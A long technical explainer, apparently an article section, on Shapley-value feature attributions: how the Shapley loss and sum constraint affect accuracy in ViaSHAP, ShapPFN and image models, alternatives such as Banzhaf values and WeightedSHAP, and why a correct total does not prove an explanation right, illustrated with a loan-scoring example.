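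On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the summing version of a vision transformer classified 76.8% of images correctly, compared with 75.0% for the ordinary version. ResNet-50, an older type of image network, scored 76.3% with summing and 75.3% without. But Fan and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further with masked images and a Shapley loss. Their ResNet-50 also needs about 60% more computation per image than the original. Any of these changes could have raised accuracy, so the gain can't be attributed to summing. The experiment does show that a large classifier can predict by summing without losing accuracy.

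## What else in such a model can raise or lower its predictive accuracy?

A summing predictor usually trains on the Shapley loss as well as on the prediction error. The Shapley loss penalizes any function in which features interact, whereas requiring the attributions to sum to the prediction (the efficiency constraint) rules out almost no function. The choice of masking, output function and network also matters. In ViaSHAP, the summing predictor by Alkhatib and colleagues, each of these choices affected accuracy more than the efficiency constraint did.

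### How the Shapley loss penalizes interactions

Take a model with two features and a baseline prediction of zero. Their interaction is the part of the output that appears only when both are known:

q = v(12) − v(1) − v(2).

The Shapley loss leaves out the empty and full sets. With two features, that leaves {1} and {2}, which have equal probability, so the loss is

½ [v(1) − φ₁]² + ½ [v(2) − φ₂]².

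In a summing predictor, φ₁ + φ₂ must also equal v(12), so the two attributions together exceed v(1) + v(2) by q. If φ₁ exceeds v(1) by a, then φ₂ exceeds v(2) by q − a, and the loss is ½a² + ½(q − a)². This is smallest when a = q/2, which gives

smallest possible loss = q²/4.

In the loan example without the postcode, q is 0.3. The loss is smallest, at 0.0225, when the attributions equal the Shapley values, 0.25 and 0.35. Since those attributions are already exact, the network can reduce the loss further only by changing its predictions so that q gets closer to zero.

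The penalty weakens slowly as the number of features grows. Suppose there are n features and only two of them interact. The Shapley values miss v(S) by q/2 whenever S contains exactly one of the two, and fit every other subset perfectly. Under the Shapley kernel, S contains exactly one of them with probability 1/H, where H is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1). The smallest loss is therefore q²/(4H). H is 1.5 for the three-feature loan example, about 3 for 12 features and about 5.9 for an image with 196 patches.

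The sum constraint makes this penalty stricter. Without the constraint, the two attributions could equal v(1) and v(2), and the loss would be zero however large the interaction was.

A simple calculation shows what joint training could do to a prediction. Suppose other applicants' data fix v(1) at 0.1 and v(2) at 0.2, the right score for an applicant with both features is 0.6, and the prediction loss is the squared error. With weight β on the Shapley loss, training minimizes

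(q − 0.3)² + βq²/4,

which gives q = 0.3 / (1 + β/4). At ViaSHAP's default of β = 10, the interaction shrinks from 0.3 to 0.086 and the applicant's score falls from 0.6 to 0.386. A real network can also change v(1) and v(2), and classifiers usually train on a different prediction loss, so this shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

This error would not lower AUC, because the applicant with both features still has the highest score. It would lower AUC if the interaction reversed the ranking. Suppose each feature alone gives a score of 0.3, but applicants with both should score only 0.1. At β = 10, the model would give them about 0.46 and rank them as the riskiest.

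### A gap in the proof for features with no effect

To prove that ViaSHAP gives an attribution of zero to any feature that never affects the prediction, Alkhatib and colleagues also assume that the Shapley loss reaches zero. Only a generalized additive model (GAM) allows this. If the error is zero for every subset, comparing a subset with and without the irrelevant feature shows that the feature's attribution is zero.

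They also show that if training is imperfect but no subset's error exceeds ε, the irrelevant feature's attribution is at most 2ε in size. This bound is correct but not very informative when features interact. In the loan example, the exact Shapley values have an error of 0.15 on four of the six subsets, so under the bound the postcode's attribution could be as large as 0.30, almost as large as that of the debts.

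The conclusion still holds with a zero baseline, because the attributions with the lowest loss are then the exact Shapley values, which are zero for irrelevant features.

### Varying the weight of the loss

Alkhatib and colleagues trained ViaSHAP with exponentially increasing values of β, the weight on the interaction penalty. AUC hardly changed until β exceeded about 200, when the network stopped learning properly, which suggests that the penalty does little damage to accuracy below that point. Within that range, larger values brought the attributions closer to the exact Shapley values, though training generally took longer to converge. The number of subsets sampled per input, which they varied from 1 to 128, had much less effect than β.

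They also plotted the training losses for six datasets. On five of them, the Shapley loss quickly fell below the prediction loss, even when multiplied by β. On the theorem-proving dataset, the Shapley loss stayed at a level that depended on β.

The AUC may have stayed stable because most of these datasets need few interactions, or because the penalty shrank some interactions but mostly preserved the ranking of cases. Measuring how close the predicted probabilities are to the true frequencies would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only AUC for its tabular predictions.

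### The same network with and without the Shapley loss

Alkhatib and colleagues also compared the KAN version of ViaSHAP with a KAN of identical architecture trained without the Shapley loss. ViaSHAP had the higher AUC on 15 datasets, had the lower on 6, and tied on 4. They report a statistically significant difference.

Most of the average improvement comes from PC2, a software-defect dataset, where AUC rose from 0.458 to 0.827. The plain network did worse than random guessing there, so the Shapley loss seems to have fixed a model that had learned nothing useful. The average gain over all 25 datasets is 0.019, but it falls to 0.004 without PC2, and the median gain is 0.001. The next largest gain was on Indian Pines, which has 220 features, where AUC rose from 0.935 to 0.985. The largest loss was 0.012, on Abalone.

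The statistical significance is also borderline. A two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the printed averages gives a p-value of about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test of whether ViaSHAP is better gives about 0.03.

The Shapley loss might improve accuracy in two ways. It discourages interactions, which may prevent a flexible network from fitting accidental patterns in a small dataset. It also trains the network on partly masked inputs, which may stop it from relying too heavily on any one feature. Training on masked inputs without penalizing interactions would help separate these effects, but the paper doesn't include that experiment. It also doesn't specify whether the plain network predicts by summing one output per feature, so the two networks may differ in more than their loss.

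### The link function

By default, ViaSHAP applies a link function to the sum of its attributions, so the attributions add up to the score before the link rather than the probability the user sees.

A link function also allows some interactions between features in the probabilities even when there are none in the scores. Suppose two features each add 1 to a score that starts at zero. The sigmoid turns scores of 0, 1 and 2 into probabilities of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.88, so adding the second feature raises the probability by less than adding the first. Alkhatib and colleagues define the Shapley loss on the scores, which in this example have no interaction to penalize.

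Their write-up of the link function test contradicts itself. They say that the hypothesis of no difference in AUC can be rejected at the 0.05 level, then conclude that the link has no significant influence on predictive performance. The printed averages don't show which statement is wrong. AUC was higher with the link on 14 datasets, lower on 9 and tied on 2, which gives a p-value of about 0.10 in a two-sided test and 0.05 in a one-sided one.

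Some of the differences are large, regardless of the test result. Removing the link lowered AUC from 0.827 to 0.659 on PC2, from 0.996 to 0.944 on Satellite and from 0.732 to 0.686 on JM1. The average drop was 0.013, or 0.006 without PC2.

Removing the link also brought the attributions closer, by cosine similarity, to the reference Shapley values on 24 of the 25 datasets. Part of this improvement may come from how the attributions were compared. Alkhatib and colleagues note that a link can put ViaSHAP's attributions on a different scale from the reference values, and the Shapley values of a probability generally differ from those of the score it is computed from.

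The ViaSHAP model that beat the plain network in the previous experiment used a link. Without the link, ViaSHAP is ahead of the plain network on 14 datasets and behind on 10, and its average AUC excluding PC2 is about 0.002 lower. The version whose attributions sum to its actual prediction therefore shows no consistent gain from the Shapley loss.

### Masking with real values instead of averages

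Alkhatib and colleagues also trained ViaSHAP with marginal masking, replacing masked features with values drawn from 128 rows of data instead of the usual averages. AUC fell on 13 of 14 datasets and rose on the other, JM1, from 0.686 to 0.711. Over all 14, it fell by 0.028 on average. The attributions also became much worse. On 11 datasets their average R² was negative, meaning they were further from the reference values than a constant would have been.

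The paper leaves this result for further investigation. The requirement of a zero baseline may partly explain it. With average masking, only the prediction for a single artificial input must be zero. With marginal masking, the baseline is the average prediction over real rows, so the model's predictions must average zero. But the models in this experiment had no link function, and if their sums are used directly as probabilities, they should average close to the share of positive cases instead.

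A wrong baseline shifts every attribution by the same amount, which fits some of the results. On Phonemes, which has five features, the rank correlation with the reference values was 0.845 while R² was −8.2. On other datasets the order was wrong too, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation. Combining marginal masking with a bias term would test the baseline's role, because the average prediction would no longer have to be zero.

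### How ViaSHAP compares with standard models

ViaSHAP's first place in average AUC rank also depends on the choice of network. The KAN version scored higher than XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, on just over half of the 25 datasets, and higher than random forests on 16. It was well behind XGBoost on some, such as Electricity (0.930 against 0.973) and theorem proving (0.822 against 0.858). Alkhatib and colleagues used default settings for every method, so tuning could change the ranking.

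Versions of ViaSHAP built on multilayer perceptrons, which are ordinary feedforward networks, did significantly worse than the KAN version, even when they had as many parameters. On Jannis, a dataset with 54 features, the larger perceptron scored 0.569 and the KAN 0.864. Both predict by summing attributions and train on the Shapley loss, so neither requirement can explain the difference.

The table puts the ViaSHAP experiments side by side, using averages calculated from the printed AUCs.

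| Change to the model | Datasets | Average change in AUC | Without PC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the efficiency constraint | 25 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Add the Shapley loss | 25 | +0.019 | +0.004 |
| Add a link function | 25 | +0.013 | +0.006 |
| Use marginal instead of average masking | 14 | −0.028 | −0.028 |
| Use a KAN instead of a perceptron of equal size | 25 | +0.052 | +0.047 |

The efficiency constraint has the smallest effect in the table. But the ablation probably changed only whether the baseline had to be zero, in which case its row doesn't measure the effect of requiring the attributions to sum to the prediction.

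### The Shapley loss in a tabular foundation model

Sena and Azevedo adapted ViaSHAP's loss for ShapPFN, their tabular foundation model, and used marginal masking with a few randomly chosen rows. Because of ShapPFN's base term, its average prediction doesn't have to be zero, and it avoids the accuracy loss that ViaSHAP had with this kind of masking.

Adding the loss brought the summing architecture's average AUC back to nanoTabPFN's level. It raised AUC on 29 of the 45 datasets, lowered it on 15 and left it the same on one. On the DNA dataset, AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.981, more than reversing the drop from the change of architecture. On the tree-disease dataset, it rose only from 0.842 to 0.852, still far below the non-summing nanoTabPFN's 0.927. As with the change of architecture, chance variation between training runs could explain some of the average difference.

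The effect on the attributions was much larger. On 14 datasets with few enough features to run KernelSHAP, the average R² between ShapPFN's attributions and KernelSHAP's was 0.963 with the loss and 0.179 without it. In both cases, the attributions and the base term add up exactly to the model's score. Predicting by summing therefore doesn't make the individual attributions accurate, and the loss is mainly responsible for bringing them close to the Shapley values.

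Increasing the weight of the loss had a different effect from the one in ViaSHAP:

| Weight of the Shapley loss | AUC | Cosine similarity to Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.829 | 0.979 |
| 2 | 0.826 | 0.977 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.979 |
| 50 | 0.777 | 0.890 |

A heavier loss made predictions worse without improving the attributions. The other settings that Sena and Azevedo tuned changed AUC by less than 0.01.

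The weights in the two papers aren't directly comparable because the losses have different scales. Training time may also matter. Sena and Azevedo trained for a fixed 8,000 steps, while Alkhatib and colleagues ended each run when its validation performance stopped improving. If a heavier Shapley loss slows convergence, as it did in ViaSHAP, a model trained for a fixed number of steps would be less well trained for prediction.

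ShapPFN trails TabPFN v2, a leading model of the same type, which averages 0.872. But nanoTabPFN trails TabPFN v2 by just as much, so the explanations probably don't cause the gap.

### The Shapley loss in image models

The vision model by Fan and colleagues also combines summing with the Shapley loss, and it classified ImageNet photographs slightly more accurately than the ordinary networks it started from. Their comparison includes B-cosified networks, which are also interpretable and adapted from pretrained networks but don't use Shapley values. The B-cosified ResNet-50 scored 76.5%, slightly more than the summing version, so an interpretable ResNet-50 can gain about a percentage point without the Shapley loss. The B-cosified vision transformer scored 75.3%, 1.5 points below the summing one.

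Fan and colleagues also applied their method to a version of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Each patch of the image gets its own similarity score with the caption, and the total determines the match. They tested how often the right caption for an image, or the right image for a caption, ranked first or in the top five. Across two datasets, five of the eight results rose and three fell, none by more than 0.4 percentage points.

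The Shapley loss doesn't have to reduce accuracy, even on images, where interactions between patches matter a lot. Because the penalty has a finite weight, the network can keep an interaction that improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Models that restrict interactions

A GAM with one term per feature allows no interactions, so its accuracy gives a rough idea of how much a summing predictor could lose if the Shapley loss were weighted heavily enough to remove every interaction.

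Enouen and Liu compared GAMs with ordinary neural networks on four tasks:

| Task | Measure | One-feature GAM | GAM with interactions | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree species on a plot of land | Accuracy | 72.4% | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Hourly bike rentals | Normalized squared error | 17.4% | 6.23% | 6.59% |
| Bird species in photographs | Accuracy | 33.2% | 46.8% | 65.0% |
| Bird families in photographs | Accuracy | 53.7% | 66.8% | 81.8% |

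On the two tabular tasks, adding terms for small groups of features eliminated the gap. Bike rentals, for example, depend heavily on the combination of the hour and whether it is a working day. On the bird task, each feature is an image patch, and the terms cover blocks of up to three by three patches. Larger blocks helped, but the model remained far behind the ordinary network, which can combine patches from anywhere in the image.

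Giving interactions their own terms also avoids the penalty in the Shapley loss. Enouen and Liu train on masked inputs and count a term only when all its features are known. In the loan example, terms of 0.1 for work history, 0.2 for debts and 0.3 for the pair fit every masked output exactly, so the loss is zero. Splitting the pair's term equally between the two features then gives the Shapley values. The difficulty is the number of terms, since 96 features need 4,560 for pairs alone.

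Earlier designs built exact Shapley values into the network itself. *Shapley Explanation Networks* (Wang, Wang and Inouye, 2021) uses small modules that each take only a few features as input, usually two to four. Each module runs a small network on every masked version of its features and computes their Shapley values directly from the formula. The prediction is the sum of the modules' outputs. Because Shapley values are linear, adding up a feature's values across modules gives its exact Shapley value for the whole model. However, the model can't represent an interaction among more features than one module takes as input, and adding a feature to a module doubles its computation.

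Wang and colleagues also stack layers of modules to allow larger interactions, with each layer taking the previous layer's attributions as input. The final attributions still sum to the prediction, but they are no longer guaranteed to be the exact Shapley values.

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) removes the limit on the size of interactions and keeps the values exact. Each hidden unit corresponds to a set of features and outputs zero if any of them is masked. The prediction is a weighted sum of the units. Each unit's contribution is split equally among its features, so if a unit depends on three features, each gets a third. A feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. This follows from a 1963 result by the economist John Harsanyi, which also explains why each feature received q/2 in the two-feature calculation. Training needs no Shapley loss, so it doesn't penalize interactions.

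The Shapley values are exact only if every unit works in this all-or-nothing way, and units in ordinary networks don't. In the ImageNet comparison by Fan and colleagues, HarsanyiNet reached 67.1% accuracy, and BagNet, which scores small regions of the image separately and combines the results, reached 63.5%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 75.3%, but the other two also differ from it in size and design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the restrictions on interactions.

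## Are attributions more useful when the sum requirement is given up?

Attributions can fail to sum to the prediction for two reasons. A learned explainer may estimate the Shapley values badly, in which case the efficiency gap is an error and closing it helps. Or the designer may have chosen another rule, whose exact values don't add up to the prediction. Closing the gap then moves the attributions away from the values the designer wanted.

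The usual argument for replacing the sum requirement is that people mostly use attributions to rank features, and they can do that without a total. Methods that drop the requirement score better on some ranking tests, partly because they choose their attributions using nearly the same tests. But their attributions are harder to compare between inputs.

### Semivalues and the Banzhaf value

In *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1981), Pradeep Dubey, Abraham Neyman and Robert Weber worked out which rules remain if efficiency is dropped from Shapley's axioms, and called them semivalues. A semivalue is linear and symmetric, and it never gives a negative attribution to a feature that never lowers the output. If every feature always adds a fixed amount, each feature must receive exactly the amount it adds.

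*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that covers all semivalues. A semivalue is the average amount a feature adds when each of the other features is revealed with probability t, where t is drawn anew each time from some distribution between 0 and 1. The distribution determines which semivalue results. Drawing t uniformly gives the Shapley value. Fixing t at 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s to measure voting power and which weights every subset of the other features equally.

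In the loan example, work history adds 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to the four subsets of the other two features, so its Banzhaf value is 0.25. Debts get 0.35 and the postcode gets 0. These are also the Shapley values, because the only interaction is between two features and both rules split it evenly. The two rules differ on a three-way interaction, where the Shapley value gives each feature a third and the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter, leaving a quarter unassigned.

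The table uses the earlier version of the example, in which the full prediction is 0.9 instead of 0.6. It shows what each feature adds on average, depending on how many features the model already has.

| | Work history | Debts | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to no features | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Added to one feature | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Added to two features | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
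| Shapley value (weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
| Banzhaf value (weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4) | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.825 |

The Banzhaf values sum to 0.075 less than the prediction, even though they contain no estimation error. Adding a third of this gap to each value gives the Shapley values. This always works with three features, because the Shapley and Banzhaf values then differ by the same amount for every feature.

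With four features, dropping the sum requirement can even change the ranking. Suppose one feature always adds 0.18, and the other three together add 0.6, but only when the model has all three. The Shapley value gives each of the three 0.2, so they rank above the independent feature. They rank below it under the Banzhaf value, which gives them 0.15 each. The Shapley order does slightly better on both inclusion and exclusion in this example, so dropping the sum requirement does not guarantee a better ranking. In practice, the two rules often rank features similarly, according to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026).

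*Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) points out that the Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency, the sum requirement. Among semivalues, this requirement therefore sets the level of the attributions and also forces equal weights on all subset sizes, and those weights affect the ranking. Li and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem that every semivalue equals the attributions from a weighted least-squares fit plus the same constant for each feature. Changing the weights in the fit can change the ranking, whereas the constant shifts all attributions equally.

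### Why equal weights might rank features badly

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou (2022) start from the point that attributions don't need to sum to the prediction to rank features. They base their case for different weights on examples where the Shapley ranking is worse than another ranking.

They judge an order of features by how quickly it recovers the prediction. They reveal the features from the largest absolute attribution to the smallest and, after each one, record the distance between the full prediction and the expected prediction given the features revealed so far. The sum of these distances is the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP), and a lower AUP is better.

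In one of Kwon and Zou's two-feature settings, the model is 1.5x₁ + x₂ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.6. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = −2, the model predicts −0.5. Someone who knows only x₁ would expect a prediction of 2.1, which is off by 2.6, and someone who knows only x₂ would expect −3.8, which is off by 3.3. Feature 1 should therefore rank first. But the Shapley values are 2.7 for feature 1 and −3.2 for feature 2, so feature 2 ranks first by absolute value. Kwon and Zou find such inputs in all four of their settings, and more of them when the correlation is higher.

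A different weighting, which counts only what each feature adds when it arrives last, gets this input right, with attributions of 3.3 and −2.6. With two features, this rule always gives the best order under AUP, because the error left after revealing one feature is what the other adds when it arrives last. So the two-feature examples compare the Shapley value with a rule that matches the test by definition.

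With more features the match is no longer exact, but last contributions still did better than the Shapley value in a simulation with 100 equally correlated features, of which only 20 directly affected the outcome. However, they were also the hardest contributions to estimate, so Kwon and Zou take a weighted average over subset sizes and choose the weights from the data.

### Choosing the weights and testing the result

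WeightedSHAP handles each input separately:

1. Estimate by sampling how much each feature adds, on average, to subsets of each size.
2. Combine these estimates using each of a fixed list of weightings, which includes the Shapley value, first contributions only and last contributions only. (Kwon and Zou count 13 weightings, but their appendix lists 12.)
3. Rank the features under each weighting and compute a score that the user has chosen, such as AUP.
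4. Keep the weighting with the best score.

The selection adds little computation. On a fraud-detection dataset, step 1 took 20.7 seconds per input and the rest took 0.18.

The table below shows the results of the simulation with a correlation of 0.6. The last column shows how far the estimates were from each rule's own exact values.

| Rule | AUP | Error in estimating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last contributions only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
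| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP's AUP is less than half that of the Shapley value. But, as Kwon and Zou state, it could not have been higher than the Shapley value's, because the Shapley value is one of the candidates and WeightedSHAP keeps whichever has the lowest AUP. Picking the best of a dozen rankings for each input would lower the average even if every weighting were equally good overall. The two fixed rules in the table are only 0.16 apart, so much of the improvement probably comes from choosing a weighting separately for each input.

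AUP uses only the model's own outputs, so a user can compute it for any new input and get a ranking that recovers the prediction faster. Choosing attributions by their AUP therefore isn't cheating in the way that tuning a model on its test labels would be. But the comparison can't show that the chosen attributions are better in any other respect.

The tests on true labels are more informative. Kwon and Zou used four regression and four classification datasets, and tripled the number of features in each by adding noisy mixtures of the original ones. They then revealed features in the chosen order and measured how well the predictions matched the labels. On aircraft wing noise data, WeightedSHAP reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with 10 features, and the Shapley order never got an error that low. On the fraud data, WeightedSHAP reached an AUC of 0.995 with 14 features, while the Shapley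 order stayed below that.

WeightedSHAP chooses its weights without using labels, so this gain isn't guaranteed. It is still closely related to the selection criterion, since an order that quickly recovers the model's prediction will usually recover its accuracy quickly too. In the airfoil result, both orders end with the same 15 features, so if the Shapley order never gets down to 0.53, the prediction from all 15 doesn't either. WeightedSHAP's top 10 features would then predict the labels better than all 15, which is useful for feature selection but isn't the same as explaining the model's prediction.

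An appendix adds exclusion tests and a version of the inclusion test that uses average masking. WeightedSHAP also did best on most of these, but Kwon and Zou chose new weights for each test. They argue that no single attribution is best for both inclusion and exclusion, and that users should optimize for their own purpose. Testing exclusion with the weights chosen for inclusion would have shown whether the advantage carries over.

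If the goal is a good score on such a test, attributions may be unnecessary. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches directly for the order that maximizes the area under an insertion curve. It estimates the area from randomly chosen points because computing the whole curve at every step would take too long.

### Training an explainer for weighted values

A learned explainer can also estimate a semivalue. *FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) trains one for Beta Shapley values, a family of semivalues that favors either small or large subsets. The training resembles FastSHAP's, except that the weights on the squared errors depend on the chosen member of the family.

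On image classification, the explainer from Panda and colleagues had an inclusion score 27% higher than FastSHAP's on average. Both took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 images, compared with 17.89 seconds for GradCAM and 147.45 for integrated gradients. Unlike WeightedSHAP, this explainer doesn't choose weights separately for each image, so the gain can't come from picking the best ranking each time. But Panda and colleagues list eight candidate weightings and don't explain how they chose which to report. If they picked the one with the best inclusion score, some of the advantage would still come from selection. They don't report exclusion scores.

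Giving up efficiency also takes away normalization during training, which helped FastSHAP most, because it requires knowing the exact total. For other semivalues, the total is unknown until the attributions are computed. In the modified loan example, the Banzhaf values should sum to 0.825, which can't be worked out from the predictions 0.9 and 0 alone. Panda and colleagues prove an error bound for explainers whose attributions have a fixed sum, but they treat the constraint as an optional penalty in training.

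Their proof that the regression returns the weighted values is also approximate. It assumes that the number of features is much larger than the parameters of the weighting, which go up to 16. That is reasonable for CIFAR-10 images, which have 1,024 pixels, but not for the loan example.

### What a fixed total is good for

In the report version of their paper, Neyman, Dubey and Weber describe efficiency as a natural requirement when the goal is fair division. Explaining a prediction can be a similar task. If a lender tells an applicant that debts account for 0.35 of a risk score of 0.6, the applicant will assume that other features account for the remaining 0.25.

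A fixed total also makes attributions comparable between inputs. Suppose an image classifier outputs 1 for "dog" if at least one of ten patches is visible, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each patch is 0.1. Under the Banzhaf value, a patch gets credit only when the other nine are all masked, which happens for one subset in 512, so each patch gets about 0.002 and the ten together get about 0.02. In another photograph, only one patch shows the dog, and both methods give it 1. The classifier outputs 1 for both images, but their Banzhaf totals differ by a factor of about 50.

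WeightedSHAP makes comparisons even harder because it may use different weightings for two applicants. A debt attribution of 0.3 could be an average over small subsets for one applicant and over large subsets for the other. Choosing the weights separately for each input also breaks linearity, so the method as a whole is not a semivalue, even though each candidate on the list is one.

Uneven totals also cause problems in training. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trained vision transformers to predict attributions, using noisy estimates that take little compute as the training targets. For Shapley values, the network's outputs were more accurate than the estimates it learned from, and about as accurate as KernelSHAP with 10,000 to 40,000 model evaluations.

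Banzhaf values were harder for the network to learn. It had lower squared error than the noisy estimates but ranked the patches within each image less accurately. The same happened with LIME, which fits an additive model to the outputs on masked images, using its own subset weights. Under both methods, most images had very small attributions, and the few with large ones dominated the squared error. A network could therefore achieve a low error by fitting those few and predicting almost zero for the rest.

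Covert and colleagues say the scale of Shapley values is more consistent partly because of the efficiency axiom. With 196 patches, the Banzhaf value depends almost entirely on subsets of 84 to 112 patches. Half an image is often enough for a classifier to make a confident prediction, so adding one more patch doesn't change the output. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every subset size, including small ones where adding a patch still changes the output.

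Rescaling each image's estimates to the same overall size improved the rankings, which were then better than those from the noisy estimates. Because the scaling factor came from noisy data, rescaling also introduced a bias, and the squared error went up. So networks can learn attributions without a fixed total, but training needs a fix that Shapley values didn't require.

### Keeping the total and dropping other axioms

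In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) take the opposite view to Kwon and Zou. They argue that efficiency is the one axiom that matters for explanations, because it ties the attributions to the quantity being explained. They also argue that the other axioms have little justification outside game theory. They describe two families of rules whose attributions always sum to that quantity.

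Methods in the Weber set reveal features one at a time, as the Shapley value does, but can make some orders more likely than others. If work history always comes before debts in the loan example, the attributions are 0.1, 0.5 and 0. A designer might choose such an order to reflect what causes what. Methods in the Harsanyi set split each interaction among the features involved, in any proportion. Splitting the extra 0.3 in proportion to what each feature adds alone gives 0.2, 0.4 and 0. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) applies both families to the width of prediction intervals to find which features make a model's predictions uncertain.

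Both examples sum to 0.6 and assign zero to the postcode, but they do not have the equal treatment that symmetry and the Shapley formula require. The paper's section heading "Efficiency is all you need" overstates the point, because an equal split across all features is also efficient. The Weber and Harsanyi sets exclude that split only because their construction gives zero to features with no effect.

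Il Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with proportional marginal effects, a rule that divides the variance of a model's output over a whole dataset. In their example, the model adds two independent features, X₁ and X₂, and ignores a third, X₃, which has a correlation of ρ with X₁. Shapley values give X₃ a share of ρ²/4. At ρ = 0.8 that is 16%, which comes out of X₁'s half. Proportional marginal effects give X₁ and X₂ half each and X₃ nothing. Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so the sum requirement doesn't help choose between them. Whether crediting X₃ is a mistake depends on the question, since X₃ carries information about X₁ even though the model never uses X₃.

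Linearity is another axiom that could be dropped. Li and colleagues prove that a value function can be changed so that every Shapley value stays the same but a different order of features has the best inclusion score. They blame linearity rather than efficiency, because a linear rule that turns 2ⁿ outputs into n attributions must give the same attributions to many different models. If they are right, changing the weights on subset sizes, as WeightedSHAP does, doesn't solve the problem.

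The egalitarian least core keeps efficiency and drops only linearity. It chooses attributions that have the right total and minimize the largest shortfall between any subset's attributions and its own output, breaking ties by the smallest sum of squares. In the loan example it gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Li and colleagues propose dropping both axioms. Their experiments suggest that this can improve inclusion scores compared with rules that drop only efficiency, so the sum constraint may not be the main cause of the weak rankings.

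### Rescaling a score to the right total

Another approach is to rescale scores that have no natural total. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) does this with counterfactuals, which are inputs similar to the original that get a different decision from the model. A simple importance score for a feature is the fraction of counterfactuals that change it. These scores add up to the average number of features changed per counterfactual, which is usually more than 1.

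For each counterfactual, their normalized version gives every changed feature 1/c, where c is the number of features changed, and then averages these values across the counterfactuals. These averages sum to 1, the size of the change in a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the bank rejects applicants with scores above 0.5, and two counterfactuals would reverse the decision on the loan applicant. One changes only the debts, and the other changes the work history and the postcode.

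| Score | Work history | Debts | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Normalized frequency | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Shapley values of the decision | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Normalizing corrects the total but still credits the postcode, which has no effect on the decision. It also lowers the score for work history, because that feature shares its counterfactual with the postcode.

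On three datasets about credit and income, normalization hardly changed the rankings. The rank correlation between the original and normalized scores was between 0.97 and 0.99, and the two performed almost identically on tests of whether the top features could reverse a decision. Removing unnecessary changes from the counterfactuals changed the rankings much more, with rank correlations between 0.03 and 0.77. Albini and colleagues prove that once every change in a counterfactual is necessary, the normalized scores equal the Shapley values of the decision. They extend the result to the Banzhaf value, but this holds only if the Banzhaf values are rescaled too. With three necessary changes, each has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4, while its normalized score is 1/3.

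## Does a correct sum show that an explanation is right?

The sum constraint is a single equation. An explanation of n features contains n numbers, so the constraint leaves n − 1 of them free. For the loan applicant with the score of 0.6, these attributions range from perfect to absurd:

| | Work history | Debts | Postcode | Total | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
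| Equal split | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.065 |
| Everything to work history | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.245 |
| Arbitrary numbers | 5.00 | −4.40 | 0 | 0.60 | 45.1 |
| Estimate with the wrong total | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.57 | 0.0003 |

The only estimate in the table with the wrong total is far closer to the exact values than the other three. A large efficiency gap g does show that the attributions are wrong, because the squared error is at least g²/n, but individual attributions can be wrong by any amount even when the gap is zero.

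The gap is also useless as a check once the attributions have been normalized, because normalization removes it even for random numbers. For example, the attributions in Sena and Azevedo's tabular model summed exactly with or without the Shapley loss, but they were close to the Shapley values only when the model was trained with that loss.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs of the same sampling estimator can also give different attributions, even when the model and input stay fixed. Each run's attributions add up exactly to the prediction minus that run's baseline, so the sum can't show which run is most accurate.

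### The total depends on the baseline and the scale

Exact attributions can also differ because they compare the input with different baselines. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets ½, because neither has any effect without the other. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already equals 1, so the second gets the full 1. Both explanations sum to the model's output.

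*Explaining a simple OR function*, an example in the SHAP software library's documentation, uses a model that predicts survival for anyone who is young or female. The prediction for a young boy is 1. When he is compared with a group in which everyone survives, his youth gets an attribution of 0.14 and his sex gets −0.14. The second value is negative because masking combines the boy's sex with the age of adult women in the group, producing adult men, for whom the model predicts death. When he is compared with young women only, both features get 0. The attributions sum to the correct total, zero, in both cases.

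Hentschel (2026) argues in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* that the question being asked should determine the comparison group. In practice, analysts often choose the full training sample, a random subsample or a few cluster centers because these are convenient or seem representative.

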